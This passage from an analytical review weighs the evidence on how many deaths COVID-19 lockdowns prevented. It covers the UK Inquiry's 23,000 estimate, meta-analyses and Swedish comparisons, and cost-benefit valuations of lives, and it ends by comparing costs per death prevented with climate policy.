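The Inquiry published its report on the government's decisions in November 2025. Its executive summary said that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48 percent, or approximately 23,000. (Taking 48 percent of 48,600 gives about 23,300, and subtracting one toll from the other gives 23,000. The difference is trivial beside a range of 10,000 to 33,000.)

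In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the estimate and could mislead the public. It did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

The regulator also pointed out that the Inquiry had presented the 23,000 as the effect of the lockdown alone. Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week, but the journal article had not made this clear.

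The UK Covid-19 Inquiry replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). Its secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and pointed out that the main report said "estimated" and "could have". He promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. But the Inquiry kept its finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives, because the finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model. Connah said the point about the voluntary measures "does not change the position".

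Accounting for the advice of 16 March lowers the estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Deaths in the first wave depend roughly on how many people have the virus when the lockdown starts, so a fall from 48,600 deaths to 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier implies that, before any measures, the epidemic was growing about 1.9-fold a week. If the advice halved the growth rate, the epidemic grew only about 1.4-fold in the week before the lockdown, and an order on 16 March, with no earlier week of advice, would have prevented about 13,000 deaths instead of 23,000. If R was already falling below 1 that week, as Wood and Wit think, the order would have prevented fewer still.

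Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of the government's pandemic policy, made a similar objection. They also wrongly complained that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal; Knock and colleagues published theirs in *Science Translational Medicine*. Their best point was that the Inquiry had itself criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts.

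The case for acting earlier is much stronger than the case for any particular number. An epidemic that nearly doubles every week does far more damage if a government acts a week later, whichever measures it uses. The evidence that a lockdown was necessary is weaker. Sunak recalled that as late as 19 March the chief medical officer thought the steps already announced would be enough if about 75 percent of people complied. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that if the advisory measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "not necessary at all".

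## Observational studies of what the restrictions achieved

By the summer of 2020, researchers could study what had happened under the restrictions instead of projecting it. Their estimates of the deaths that restrictions prevented in Europe's first wave range from about 6,000 to about 3 million. Weak data and methods explain some of that gap, but most of it comes from different assumptions about what people would have done without orders.

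### Why the effect of an order is hard to isolate

Suppose people hear about full hospitals and start staying at home on 16 March, and the government orders a lockdown on 23 March. Deaths keep rising until April and then fall. The fall may have begun with the people who stayed at home a week before the order, even though it looks like an effect of the lockdown. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution in which people who die of COVID-19 do so about 26 days after infection on average. Deaths on the day of an order therefore mostly reflect infections from weeks before.

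They also point out that governments use a lockdown as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and that every wave ends eventually. We would therefore see cases rise, a lockdown begin and cases fall in one country after another even if lockdowns did nothing.

Governments are also likely to tighten restrictions when many people are dying, so strict countries can have higher death rates than lenient ones even when the restrictions save lives.

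| Design | What researchers compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same place before and after an order | Everything else that changed that month, including fear |
| Neighbouring places | Places close together, with and without an order | People cross borders and hear the same news |
| Countries or states | Stricter places with more lenient ones | The virus arrived earlier in some places, and deaths prompted some of the restrictions |

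### Three million lives

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, produced the 3 million figure with a before-and-after design. They worked backwards from daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate R, using a model in which R could change only on a day when a government introduced a measure. R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and they attributed an 81 percent cut to lockdown alone. They then reran the epidemic with R held at its starting level, which gave 3.1 million more deaths.

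Flaxman and colleagues called this counterfactual "illustrative only". The figure of 3.1 million deaths ignores the contacts they expected people to cut without orders, which makes it too high, and deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which makes it too low. The first problem is probably much bigger. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths is 0.8 percent of the population. If 1 percent of infected people die, more than 80 percent of the population would have had to catch the virus by early May, with no one choosing to reduce their contacts. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state still cited the work in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

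Sweden casts doubt on the 81 percent estimate. It had no lockdown, yet Flaxman and colleagues estimated that its R had also fallen below 1. Their model can fit this because it allows the last measure in each country to have its own local effect, and Sweden's last measure was a ban on public events. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) point out in *A Reply to “Comment on ‘A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis’”* that the ban then appears to do almost nothing in Denmark but to stop the epidemic in Sweden. The model probably attributes to the last measure a fall in R that several measures and public fear produced together.

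In a commentary on Flaxman and colleagues' *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected that R falls anyway as people become immune. This is true but hardly matters here, because Flaxman and colleagues estimated that at most 4 percent of people had caught the virus, which would lower R from 3.8 to about 3.65.

Immunity matters more for the 3.1 million, because people differ in how many others they meet and how easily they catch the virus. The most exposed people catch it first, so an epidemic slows sooner than it would in a population of identical people. Wood and colleagues give a formula for *x*, the share of people infected by the end:

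*x* = 1 − (1 + (λ − 1) × R0 × *x*)^(−1/(λ − 1))

λ measures how much people vary, and a λ close to 1 gives the simple equation for identical people. With an R0 of 2.4, 88 percent of people would be infected under that equation. With a λ of 2.9, one estimate for England and Scotland, the share would be about 44 percent, which would also halve the deaths. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper that argues against lockdowns, reports that Colombo and colleagues allowed for such variation in a version of Flaxman's model and estimated 132,400 lives saved instead of 3.1 million.

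### Did infections peak before the lockdowns?

Flaxman and colleagues also assumed that R stays constant during a lockdown, and Wood and colleagues explain why it shouldn't. R drops at first because infected people at home soon run out of relatives to infect, but nurses, drivers and other key workers go on meeting people. Over time, key workers make up a growing share of the remaining infections, and the average R rises again. When Wood and colleagues let R change smoothly in Flaxman and colleagues' model for England, they estimated that infections peaked before the first lockdown. Wood and Wit found the same when they rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also suggested an earlier peak.

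Wood and colleagues estimated daily infections from daily deaths in ten European countries. Infections began to fall when the lockdown was ordered in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the other waves, infections peaked before the order or fell without a lockdown.

This is good evidence that countries often did not need a lockdown to stop infections growing, but weaker evidence that infections would have fallen quickly without one. When the first lockdowns began, R was clearly below 1 only in England, Italy and the Netherlands, and around 1 in most of the other countries. At an R of 1, new infections stay at their peak level. Many governments had also closed schools or banned gatherings by then, so voluntary distancing alone does not explain why infections stopped growing.

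*Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) compares the fall in deaths under England's lockdown in early 2021 with a hypothetical slower fall. Deaths fell by 28 percent a week, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by 10 percent a week, about 65,100 people would have died. The 10 percent rate is only an illustration, and vaccines contributed to the actual fall, but the calculation shows how a lockdown could save tens of thousands of lives even if infections had already peaked. It also suggests ending a lockdown early, since all but about 1,700 of the 33,773 deaths came in the first 60 days.

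### Across a local border

Comparing neighbouring areas deals with some of these problems. Goolsbee and Syverson, whose study the British Treasury reviewed in 2020, used mobile-phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. They attributed most of the fall in visits to people's own choices and only a small part to official orders.

In a made-up example, visits to shops fall by 50 percent in a town with no order and by 56 percent in a neighboring town with one. Both towns hear the same news and face a similar risk from the virus, so researchers would attribute 6 percentage points of the drop to the order and the other 50 to fear.

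However, news that the next county has closed its bars may persuade people on both sides of the border to stay at home, and this design would count the resulting drop in visits as voluntary. Phone data also measure visits, not infections. An evening in a crowded bar is riskier than a trip to a hardware shop, so an order that closes bars could cut infections by more than it cuts visits.

*Amplitude-Phase Analysis of the COVID-19 Point Process and the Early Countermeasures* (Tripoli, Santoro and Masak, 2026) separates the timing of infections from their number over the first 120 days of the epidemic in each of the 50 American states. States that brought in restrictions earlier tended to have flatter curves, with infections spread over a longer time. But there was no significant link between how strict a state's restrictions were and its total number of infections.

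A flatter curve can save lives even if the total number of infections stays the same, because hospitals are less likely to overflow. The finding about totals is less reliable because tests were scarce that spring, so many infections went unrecorded, and because 50 states are too few to detect a modest effect.

### Herby, Jonung and Hanke's 3.2 percent

The 6,000 figure comes from a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. In *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (2024), Herby, Jonung and Hanke use "lockdown" for any policy with at least one compulsory measure, such as a mask mandate, so they estimate the effect of restrictions in general.

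The reviewers started with 19,646 search results, read 146 studies closely and kept 32, of which 22 gave results they could put on a common scale. They kept only studies of deaths that used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in deaths in stricter places with the change in more lenient ones over the same period. If deaths rise by 90 per million in strict places and by 100 in lenient ones, the estimate is that the restrictions prevented 10 deaths per million.

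These rules excluded the study by Flaxman and colleagues, all other epidemic models, and studies of single places such as Sweden. Herby and colleagues also excluded studies of timing alone, and admit they left this rule out of their published protocol by mistake.

Eight of the 22 studies used the Oxford index of strictness that Hale and colleagues built. The average European country scored 76 out of 100 in March and April 2020, and Herby and colleagues compared this with a score of 44 for a country that only issued recommendations. They gave more weight to studies with less statistical noise. The weighted average was 3.2 percent fewer deaths by the end of June, or about 6,000 fewer in Europe and 4,000 fewer in the United States.

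They then combined studies of separate measures, such as school and business closures, and estimated that the measures reduced deaths by 10.7 percent, saving about 23,000 lives in Europe. They note that flu kills about 72,000 people in Europe each year. That comparison is between lives saved and lives lost, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions were worth their cost.

### Objections and replies

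Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2022), in *Comments on the "John Hopkins" Meta Study*, objected that the first version of the meta-analysis gave about 90 percent of the weight to a single study. That study compared the strictness of restrictions with deaths at the same time. Restrictions can't affect deaths immediately, so the study must have measured how deaths affect restrictions.

In the published version, the same study has only 9 percent of the weight. It still lowers the average reduction in deaths, because it estimated that restrictions raised deaths by 11.7 percent. The other seven studies average a 4.8 percent reduction, compared with 3.2 percent when it is included. The objection is therefore correct, but it changes the published result much less than it changed the first version.

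Herby and colleagues think backwards causation is a minor problem in general. They argue that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that no European country had more than one recorded death per million when it first brought in strict measures. This answers the concern well for the first orders but not for later changes. Their own appendix includes a worrying example, a study in which stricter measures went with many more deaths when the researchers allowed a delay of two weeks or less, and with fewer deaths when they allowed three weeks.

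Weighting the studies by precision is a further weakness, because a precise estimate can still be biased. Two of the eight studies have 58 percent of the weight. A simple average of all eight gives 8.9 percent, and the largest single estimate is 35 percent, which would mean about 103,000 lives saved in Europe.

The 10.7 percent also includes some strange results. Limits on gatherings appear to raise deaths by 5.9 percent. Herby and colleagues suggest that such limits pushed people to meet indoors, which is possible, but reverse causation seems at least as likely. If the three measures that appear harmful had no effect, the total reduction in deaths would be about 18 percent.

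Nicolas Banholzer and two colleagues criticised the first version on other grounds, which Banholzer summarised on a statistics blog in *3 examples of post-publication review (ecology, the underground economy, and "lockdowns")* (2022). They thought that the term "lockdown" was too vague, that its effect should be the combined effect of several measures, and that the selection rules excluded too much good research. In their 2023 reply, Herby and colleagues conceded that a country that only cancelled public events would count as locked down, but said that the average country did far more and that their 10.7 percent figure does combine the measures. They also argued that the models Banholzer preferred cannot separate the effects of orders from those of voluntary distancing.

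They are right about the models. But their baseline is a country whose government gives strong advice, and they accept that some restrictions may have been necessary to make people change their behaviour. The 3.2 percent is therefore an estimate of what strict measures added to milder ones, and it cannot show that a government could have done nothing with few additional deaths.

### Sixty studies, and a dispute about the question

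Ahmed, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of empiric studies on lockdowns, workplace closures, and other non-pharmaceutical interventions*, reviewed 60 observational studies from the first year of the pandemic. They used "lockdown" to mean only an order to stay at home. Lockdown was associated with fewer cases or slower growth in all 23 studies of cases, a lower reproduction number (R) in all 11 studies that measured it, and fewer deaths or slower growth in all seven studies of deaths.

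They tested these results with a sign test, which treats each study as an independent coin toss. If lockdowns did nothing, the chance of all seven studies pointing the same way would be 1 in 64. The test covers only the direction of an effect, so seven studies finding that lockdowns cut deaths by 2 percent would give the same result as seven finding that they cut deaths by half. The studies also often used the same data, so they are not fully independent.

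Six of the studies reported how fast cases grew before and after a lockdown. The median growth rate fell from 18 percent a day, which doubles cases in about four days, to 3.8 percent, which doubles them in about 19. Voluntary distancing probably caused some of the drop. Ahmed and colleagues rated every study of infections and deaths as having at least a moderate risk of confounding, meaning that something other than the lockdown could explain the result. Their estimate that lockdown raised unemployment by 4.5 percentage points has the same problem, because frightened customers stay away from shops even without a lockdown.

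The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, reached a stronger conclusion in August 2023, finding that measures such as masks, distancing and lockdowns "can provide powerful, effective and prolonged reductions in viral transmission". Hanke, Herby and Jonung (2023) objected in *The Puzzling Royal Society Report on Covid-19* that this conclusion exaggerated what orders had achieved. They explained in National Review that the Royal Society had looked at how society as a whole responded, while their own work covered only compulsory measures. If so, the two conclusions are compatible, because people can cut transmission sharply while orders are responsible for only part of the cut.

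### Sweden

Sweden is the most famous test of what happens without a lockdown, though it did have some restrictions, including a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. According to Wood and colleagues, epidemic modellers at Imperial had projected about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. The modellers clearly underestimated what advice and mild restrictions could do.

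Many more people died in Sweden than in the other Nordic countries in spring 2020. But Herby (2026) notes in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* that Sweden's excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 were low by European standards and, on most estimates, roughly similar to those of its neighbours.

Estimates of excess deaths are uncertain for a small country. Sweden had 46,554 deaths in the seven months to September 2020. At that pace, a 2 percent error in the expected number of deaths is about 3,000 over two years, close to the number of lives some researchers think a lockdown would have saved. If few frail people died in 2019, for example, the expected number for 2020 will be too low and the excess too high. Low excess deaths over two years also don't show that the deaths in spring 2020 were unavoidable, because vaccines arrived before the period ended and might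 have prevented deaths postponed until then.

Several teams have used a method called synthetic control to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden. They compare Sweden with a weighted mix of countries that locked down, choosing the weights so that the mix resembles Sweden before the lockdowns. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut deaths by about 38 percent. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, estimated a 40 percent reduction. Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023), in *The unseen toll*, estimated that a lockdown would have prevented up to 4,411 deaths.

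Herby (2026) thinks these effects are illusions. The first two teams matched the countries on only about two weeks of data, far too little to show how widely the virus had already spread. Stockholm had its winter holiday in the last week of February, when skiers were bringing the virus home from the Alps. When Herby split Sweden into four parts by holiday week and repeated the analysis, a large effect appeared only in the part that includes Stockholm, although all four had the same policy.

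This is a clever test, but it proves less than Herby claims. A lockdown saves more lives where more people are infected, so even a very effective one would have saved many lives around Stockholm and few elsewhere. Herby accepts that a lockdown might have helped around Stockholm.

The stronger point is that a gap like Sweden's could easily be due to chance. Ege and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the other 29 countries, treating each in turn as the one that had avoided a lockdown, and at least four showed an effect as large as Sweden's by the end of the period. The number of lives a lockdown would have saved in Sweden is therefore very uncertain, but this doesn't show that it was zero.

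### How much needed an order

Nobody in this dispute denies that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, and even Herby and colleagues write that physical distancing is effective. Most of the evidence also favours acting early. Tripoli and colleagues found flatter curves in states that acted early, and Johnson's calculation implies that most of a lockdown's benefit comes in its first weeks. Herby and colleagues disagree, because they think places that the virus hit early and hard had high death rates regardless of when they acted.

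Studies disagree about how many deaths compulsory restrictions prevented beyond what advice alone would have, which is what a government choosing between orders and advice needs to know. Flaxman and colleagues did not measure this, because they compared lockdowns with a population that carried on as normal, and no such population existed. For the first wave, estimates of what orders added range from about 3 percent fewer deaths to about 40 percent. The low estimates are probably too low, because rising deaths led governments to impose restrictions, which makes restrictions look less effective. The high estimates depend on a few weeks of data from one country. A figure between 5 and 20 percent seems most plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

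The effect of an order is hard to measure partly because the order also acts as a message to the public. Herby and colleagues cite a British survey that compared answers given on the same day, just before and just after the first lockdown was announced. People who answered afterwards were more worried and more likely to say they had stopped going out. Some voluntary distancing therefore happened because governments gave orders, and a comparison between orders and advice can miss this effect.

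Evidence that much of the fall in contacts in 2020 was voluntary is a poor reason to expect people to cut emissions without orders. Staying at home in March 2020 protected people and their families straight away, whereas giving up flying offers no such immediate protection, so fear is unlikely to cut emissions the way it cut contacts.

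## Cost-benefit studies of restrictions and of climate policy

Even an exact count of the deaths that restrictions prevented would not show whether they were worth their cost, so economists convert deaths, lost income and other harms into one unit, usually money, and compare the totals. The result can depend more on the conversion rate they choose than on the epidemic.

Suppose that restrictions prevent 100,000 deaths and that each person saved would have lived ten more years in good health. During the pandemic, the British health service normally paid up to £30,000 for a year of full health. At that price, the restrictions are worth 100,000 × 10 × £30,000, or £30 billion. Economists who value each life at £2 million would say £200 billion. If the restrictions cost £100 billion, they are worth their cost only by the second method, although the number of lives saved is the same in both.

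### Where the prices come from

The higher price is a VSL, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, part of a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an example. If people would pay an average of $50 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $50 ÷ 0.00001, or $5 million. This does not mean that any of them would accept death for $5 million.

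Researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or studying their behaviour. Survey respondents don't have to pay the sums they name, so they may overstate them. Studies of behaviour often look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, which leaves out retired people. The results vary enormously. A survey in Kuwait implied a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $18 million to $32 million. A study of Australian wages implied 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars, depending on the statistical model. American house prices suggest that 67-year-olds pay less than $3,453 a year to cut their risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is a VSL of under $3.5 million. For 87-year-olds, the VSL is under $629,000.

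The OECD's reviewers collected 277 studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 49 countries. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* suggests $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world. It suggests about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries, because poorer people can pay less to avoid the same risk. The new value for OECD member countries is $7.1 million, compared with $4.6 million for the 2012 value updated for inflation and growth. A policy that saves lives in rich countries can therefore look about 50% more valuable because economists pooled different studies in a different way.

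QALYs weight each year a person would live by the person's health, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven QALYs. The price put on a QALY usually reflects what a health budget can buy. If the health service can buy a year of full health elsewhere for £30,000, paying more than that per QALY for a new treatment loses more health than it gains.

Economists can also convert a VSL into a value per year of life. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, divided an official American VSL of $10.63 million by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, giving distant years less weight, and got $455,484 a year, more than ten times the British limit.

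A wellbeing year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. It can capture loneliness or boredom, which QALYs mostly miss. Economists often treat one QALY as six WELLBYs, reasoning that a healthy person scores about 8 and that life at a score of 2 is no better than death.

The review *COVID-19 and economic studies* cites an argument by the economists Freeman and Groom that neither a VSL nor the health service's QALY price is suitable for evaluating a lockdown. A VSL comes from the choices people make when they face tiny risks, and the QALY price is based on what small changes in the health budget can buy. Neither measures what a society should pay to avoid hundreds of thousands of deaths at once.

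### A $5 trillion gain that depends on age

In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (April 2020), Thunström, Newbold and colleagues compared social distancing in the United States with an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour. Distancing included official advice as well as closures. They assumed it would cut contacts by 38 percent, based on Australia's measures against the 1918 influenza. In their model, distancing reduced infections from 287 million to 188 million, kept hospitals from being overwhelmed and prevented 1.24 million deaths. At $10 million a life, the lives saved are worth $12.4 trillion.

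The researchers assumed that the economy would shrink by 6.2 percent in 2020 with social distancing and by 2 percent without it. Over 30 years, distancing would reduce output by $7.2 trillion, but they valued the lives saved at about $12.4 trillion, for a net gain of about $5.2 trillion. The gain disappears if the average life saved is worth less than $5.85 million.

That threshold matters because four fifths of the Americans who had died of COVID-19 by the end of May 2020 were 65 or older. Robinson and colleagues recalculated the benefits with three rules for how VSL changes with age:

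| How VSL changes with age | Average value per COVID-19 death | Value of 1.24 million lives | Net result of distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every age | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | +$6.0 trillion |
| Rises to middle age, then falls | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | +$3.1 trillion |
| Proportional to remaining years | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

Theory doesn't settle which rule is right. Older people have fewer years left to protect, but many have savings and fewer other things to spend them on. Most of the evidence comes from workers' wages. Some studies of workers over 50 find that VSL stays level or rises with age, while surveys that include retired people have produced conflicting results. Even the middle row depends on Robinson and colleagues' choice of wage estimates that adjust for workers' year of birth. The same study's unadjusted estimates give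 $4.18 million, which turns the gain into a loss.

More recent research has not settled how VSL varies with age. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* cites several studies in which VSL peaks in middle age, one in which it falls steadily with age, and a Japanese survey on pandemic risk that found only a weak pattern. The OECD's reviewers advise against adjusting for age, partly because many people find it offensive. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried lower values for older people in some of its analyses, it caused an outcry over a "senior discount". But a flat VSL also involves a value judgement, because it gives the same value to an 85-year-old's last few years as to a 40-year-old's next four decades.

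The economists Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam estimated that moderate distancing would save 1.76 million American lives by October 2020. They adjusted the value of a statistical life for age, from $14.7 million for young children to $1.5 million for people over 79, and valued the lives saved at just under $8 trillion in total. A flat $9 million per life would have given $15.8 trillion, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Greenstone and Nigam did not estimate the costs of distancing. Thunström and colleagues' study would show a net loss if it used Greenstone and Nigam's average of about $4.5 million per life.

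A VSL of $10 million may also be too high because the risk was so large. The benefit that Thunström and colleagues estimate comes to about $38,000 per American. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk can't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* therefore uses a lower VSL for large changes in risk. However, Robinson and colleagues note that people may pay up to twice as much to avoid risks that they dread and cannot control.

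### Same epidemic, different price

*Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares six studies by cost per life saved and the value their researchers put on a life. Four are American: Thunström and colleagues, Doti, Scherbina, and Broughel and Kotrous (2021), in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*. Miles and colleagues studied Britain, as did Rowthorn and Maciejowski.

| Study | Cost per life saved | Value of a life |
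|---|---|---|
| Thunström and colleagues | $5.8 million | $10 million |
| Doti | $1.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Scherbina | $0.7 million | $5.6 million |
| Broughel and Kotrous | $0.23 million | $0.34 million |
| Rowthorn and Maciejowski | £0.19 million | £2 million |
| Miles and colleagues | £0.45 million | £0.3 million |

Only Miles and colleagues estimated that saving a life cost more than the life's value. They compared the loss of British output with the QALYs that the lockdown saved, valued at £30,000 each. In the case most favourable to the lockdown, costs exceeded benefits by £68 billion, and in more realistic cases they were over five times the benefits. The lockdown saved about 440,000 lives at a cost of about £200 billion in the favourable case. If each life is valued at £2 million, as in Rowthorn and Maciejowski, that case gives a net gain of £680 billion.

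Broughel and Kotrous valued people by what they would go on to produce, which gives little weight to the retired, but still found that American closures and stay-at-home orders yielded a net gain of $301 billion to $551 billion. At their low value for a life, the other three American studies would all show a loss. At a VSL of $11.3 million, Broughel and Kotrous's net gain rises to more than $10 trillion.

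Miles and colleagues also asked whether Britain should continue its severe restrictions, which is a narrower and more useful question. They calculated that continuing would make sense only if a QALY were worth at least £220,000 in the best case and £3.7 million in the worst. Robinson and colleagues' American value for a year of life, roughly £350,000, would justify continuing in the best case and few others.

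### Costs of 68 and 141 times the benefits

Gigi Foster, an economist at the University of New South Wales, reached one of the harshest verdicts, reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *Australia's COVID response cost 68 times more than benefits delivered*. Foster estimated that at most 12,304 Australians would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 without lockdowns and border closures, compared with 2,353 who did, so that the policies saved at most 9,951 people. Foster counted five QALYs for each person saved and six WELLBYs for each QALY, then added 2 percent for long COVID and 50 QALYs for each of 131 deaths avoided from homicide and traffic accidents. This gave a total benefit of 343,800 WELLBYs, against an estimated cost of 23.41 million.

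Foster called these assumptions extremely favourable to lockdowns, but the figure of 12,304 deaths is too low for that. Sweden lost nearly 6,000 people in the first wave alone, and at the same rate Australia would have lost about 14,000. Correcting this error would not by itself reverse Foster's conclusion. Even if the policies had saved 200,000 people, close to 0.8 percent of Australia's population, the share that Ferguson and colleagues projected would die in an unchecked epidemic in Britain, Foster's costs would still be almost four times the benefits.

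The conclusion therefore depends on the figure of 23.41 million, which is equivalent to every Australian losing nearly one point of life satisfaction for a whole year. It is hard to believe that a loss this large had nothing to do with the virus, the worldwide recession or people's own caution.

Allen (2023), in *Lockdown*, repeats an earlier estimate that the costs of Canada's restrictions were 141 times their benefits in the first year. Allen uses "lockdown" for almost any compulsory measure, including mask mandates. To include costs beyond lost output, Allen used a thought experiment from the economist Bryan Caplan about what people would give up to avoid living under the restrictions.

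This method counts the loss of liberty, but its result depends on how much life people would give up to avoid restrictions, which is very hard to measure. If each of Canada's 38 million people would give up two months of life to avoid a year of restrictions, the total is 6.3 million life-years. If each death prevented saves ten years of life, the restrictions would have to prevent 630,000 deaths to be worthwhile. If people would give up only three days, preventing 31,000 deaths would be enough.

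Allen also compares the deaths attributed to restrictions with the deaths they prevented. The United States had 171,000 excess deaths from causes other than COVID-19 by the end of 2021. Using Herby and colleagues' estimate that restrictions reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 percent, Allen calculates that they saved 27,303 people and concludes that they killed about six times as many. But Allen attributes many of the 171,000 deaths to people avoiding hospitals for fear of infection, which they might have done without any order. Allen had earlier given 0 to 20 percent as a reasonable range for the reduction in deaths. At 20 percent, restrictions would have saved about 206,000 people, more than the 171,000 excess deaths.

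### What would have happened without orders

Thunström and colleagues compared distancing with a scenario in which nobody reacted to the virus. *Are We Better-Off?*, an Australian cost-benefit study, warns that such "do-nothing" comparisons greatly inflate the benefits of lockdowns. They also inflate the costs, because frightened people would spend less even without a lockdown.

Thunström and colleagues' totals show when this matters. Suppose that government orders were responsible for a share *b* of the lives that distancing saved and a share *c* of the lost output, and that people would have done the rest voluntarily. The net benefit of the orders, in trillions of dollars, is then

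12.4 × *b* − 7.2 × *c*

which is positive if *b* is more than about 0.58 times *c*. If the orders caused 30 percent of both, they were worth $1.6 trillion. If they caused 30 percent of the lost output but saved only 10 percent of the lives, they lost $0.9 trillion.

Nobody has measured well how much of the economic damage came from the virus and how much from the public health response. *Economic policy during Covid-19* (Joyce 2025), an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, treats them as one economic shock because their effects are "very difficult to separate". Customers stayed away from restaurants both by choice and under orders. Workers fell ill, and British factories ran short of parts because of disruption abroad that would have happened whatever the British government did.

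Joyce argues that comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in so many other ways, including how the virus spread. He also says that governments learn little from comparing a support scheme with no scheme, since doing nothing was never plausible. The same is true of restrictions. Thunström and colleagues found that distancing is better than inaction, but that doesn't show whether a government should choose orders, advice or mass testing.

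The alternative a policy is compared with can change its cost per life by far more than a dispute about VSL. *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus* (Izadi, Hatam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 studies. In one, a national lockdown in Israel cost about $45 million for each death it prevented beyond those prevented by testing, tracing and isolating cases. That is almost eight times Thunström and colleagues' cost per life, mainly because testing and tracing would already have saved many of the same people. Izadi and colleagues concluded that every strategy was probably better value than no intervention, and that vaccination was the best value.

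A larger review seems to favour restrictions. *Cost-effectiveness of preventive COVID-19 interventions* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pooled 75 studies and ranked movement restrictions first for society as a whole, with a net benefit of $21,050 per person when a year of healthy life is valued at $50,000. That is too large to come from preventing deaths alone. If an unchecked epidemic would kill 0.8 percent of people and take ten years of life from each of them, preventing every death would be worth only $4,000 per person. The rest must come from other savings, from studies of small high-risk groups or from studies that valued lives much more highly, so the ranking is weak evidence about national lockdowns.

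### Lost schooling

Thunström and Newbold's study left out the effects of school closures on children's learning and wellbeing. In December 2020, they wrote in *Is physical distancing worth it, given its tremendous costs to the economy?* (Cambridge University Press) that these effects were still largely unknown.

These effects could be large enough to matter. Suppose a country has 10 million pupils who will each earn £600,000 over a career in today's money, and a closure lowers those earnings by 1 percent. The loss is £60 billion, which is twice the benefit of preventing the 100,000 deaths in the earlier example at the QALY price, and less than a third of the benefit at £2 million a life.

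The 1 percent is an assumption, and some learning would have been lost anyway, because teachers would have fallen ill and worried parents would have kept children home. But a study that counts only the output lost in the year of the closure leaves out almost all of the lost learning. Allen is right that many early studies understated the costs in this way.

### From the price of a tonne to the price of a life

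The same arithmetic works for climate policy. Gates put the cost of the 2020 shutdown at $3,200 to $5,400 for each tonne of emissions avoided. On Bressler's estimate, one death results from every 4,434 tonnes, so:

- the shutdown, as a climate policy, cost $14 million to $24 million per death prevented
- a measure that costs $100 a tonne, the benchmark Gates used, costs about $440,000 per death prevented

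The second figure is about a thirteenth of the cost of distancing per life saved in Thunström and colleagues' study. If the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, each tonne does less damage, so both climate figures roughly double.

The shutdown avoided about 4 billion tonnes of CO2. By Bressler's estimate, that would prevent some 900,000 deaths by 2100 if later emissions don't rise to make up for the reduction. Measures costing $100 per tonne could prevent the same deaths for about 3 percent of the shutdown's cost or less, but the supply of such measures is limited, and the last tonnes a country cuts will cost more than the first.

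The climate figures are also more uncertain than they seem. Bressler's estimates for emitting a million tonnes of carbon dioxide range from 171 deaths prevented to 678 caused. At the top of that range, cutting emissions at $100 per tonne costs about $150,000 per death prevented, and at the bottom it prevents no deaths.

### Why discounting matters more for the climate

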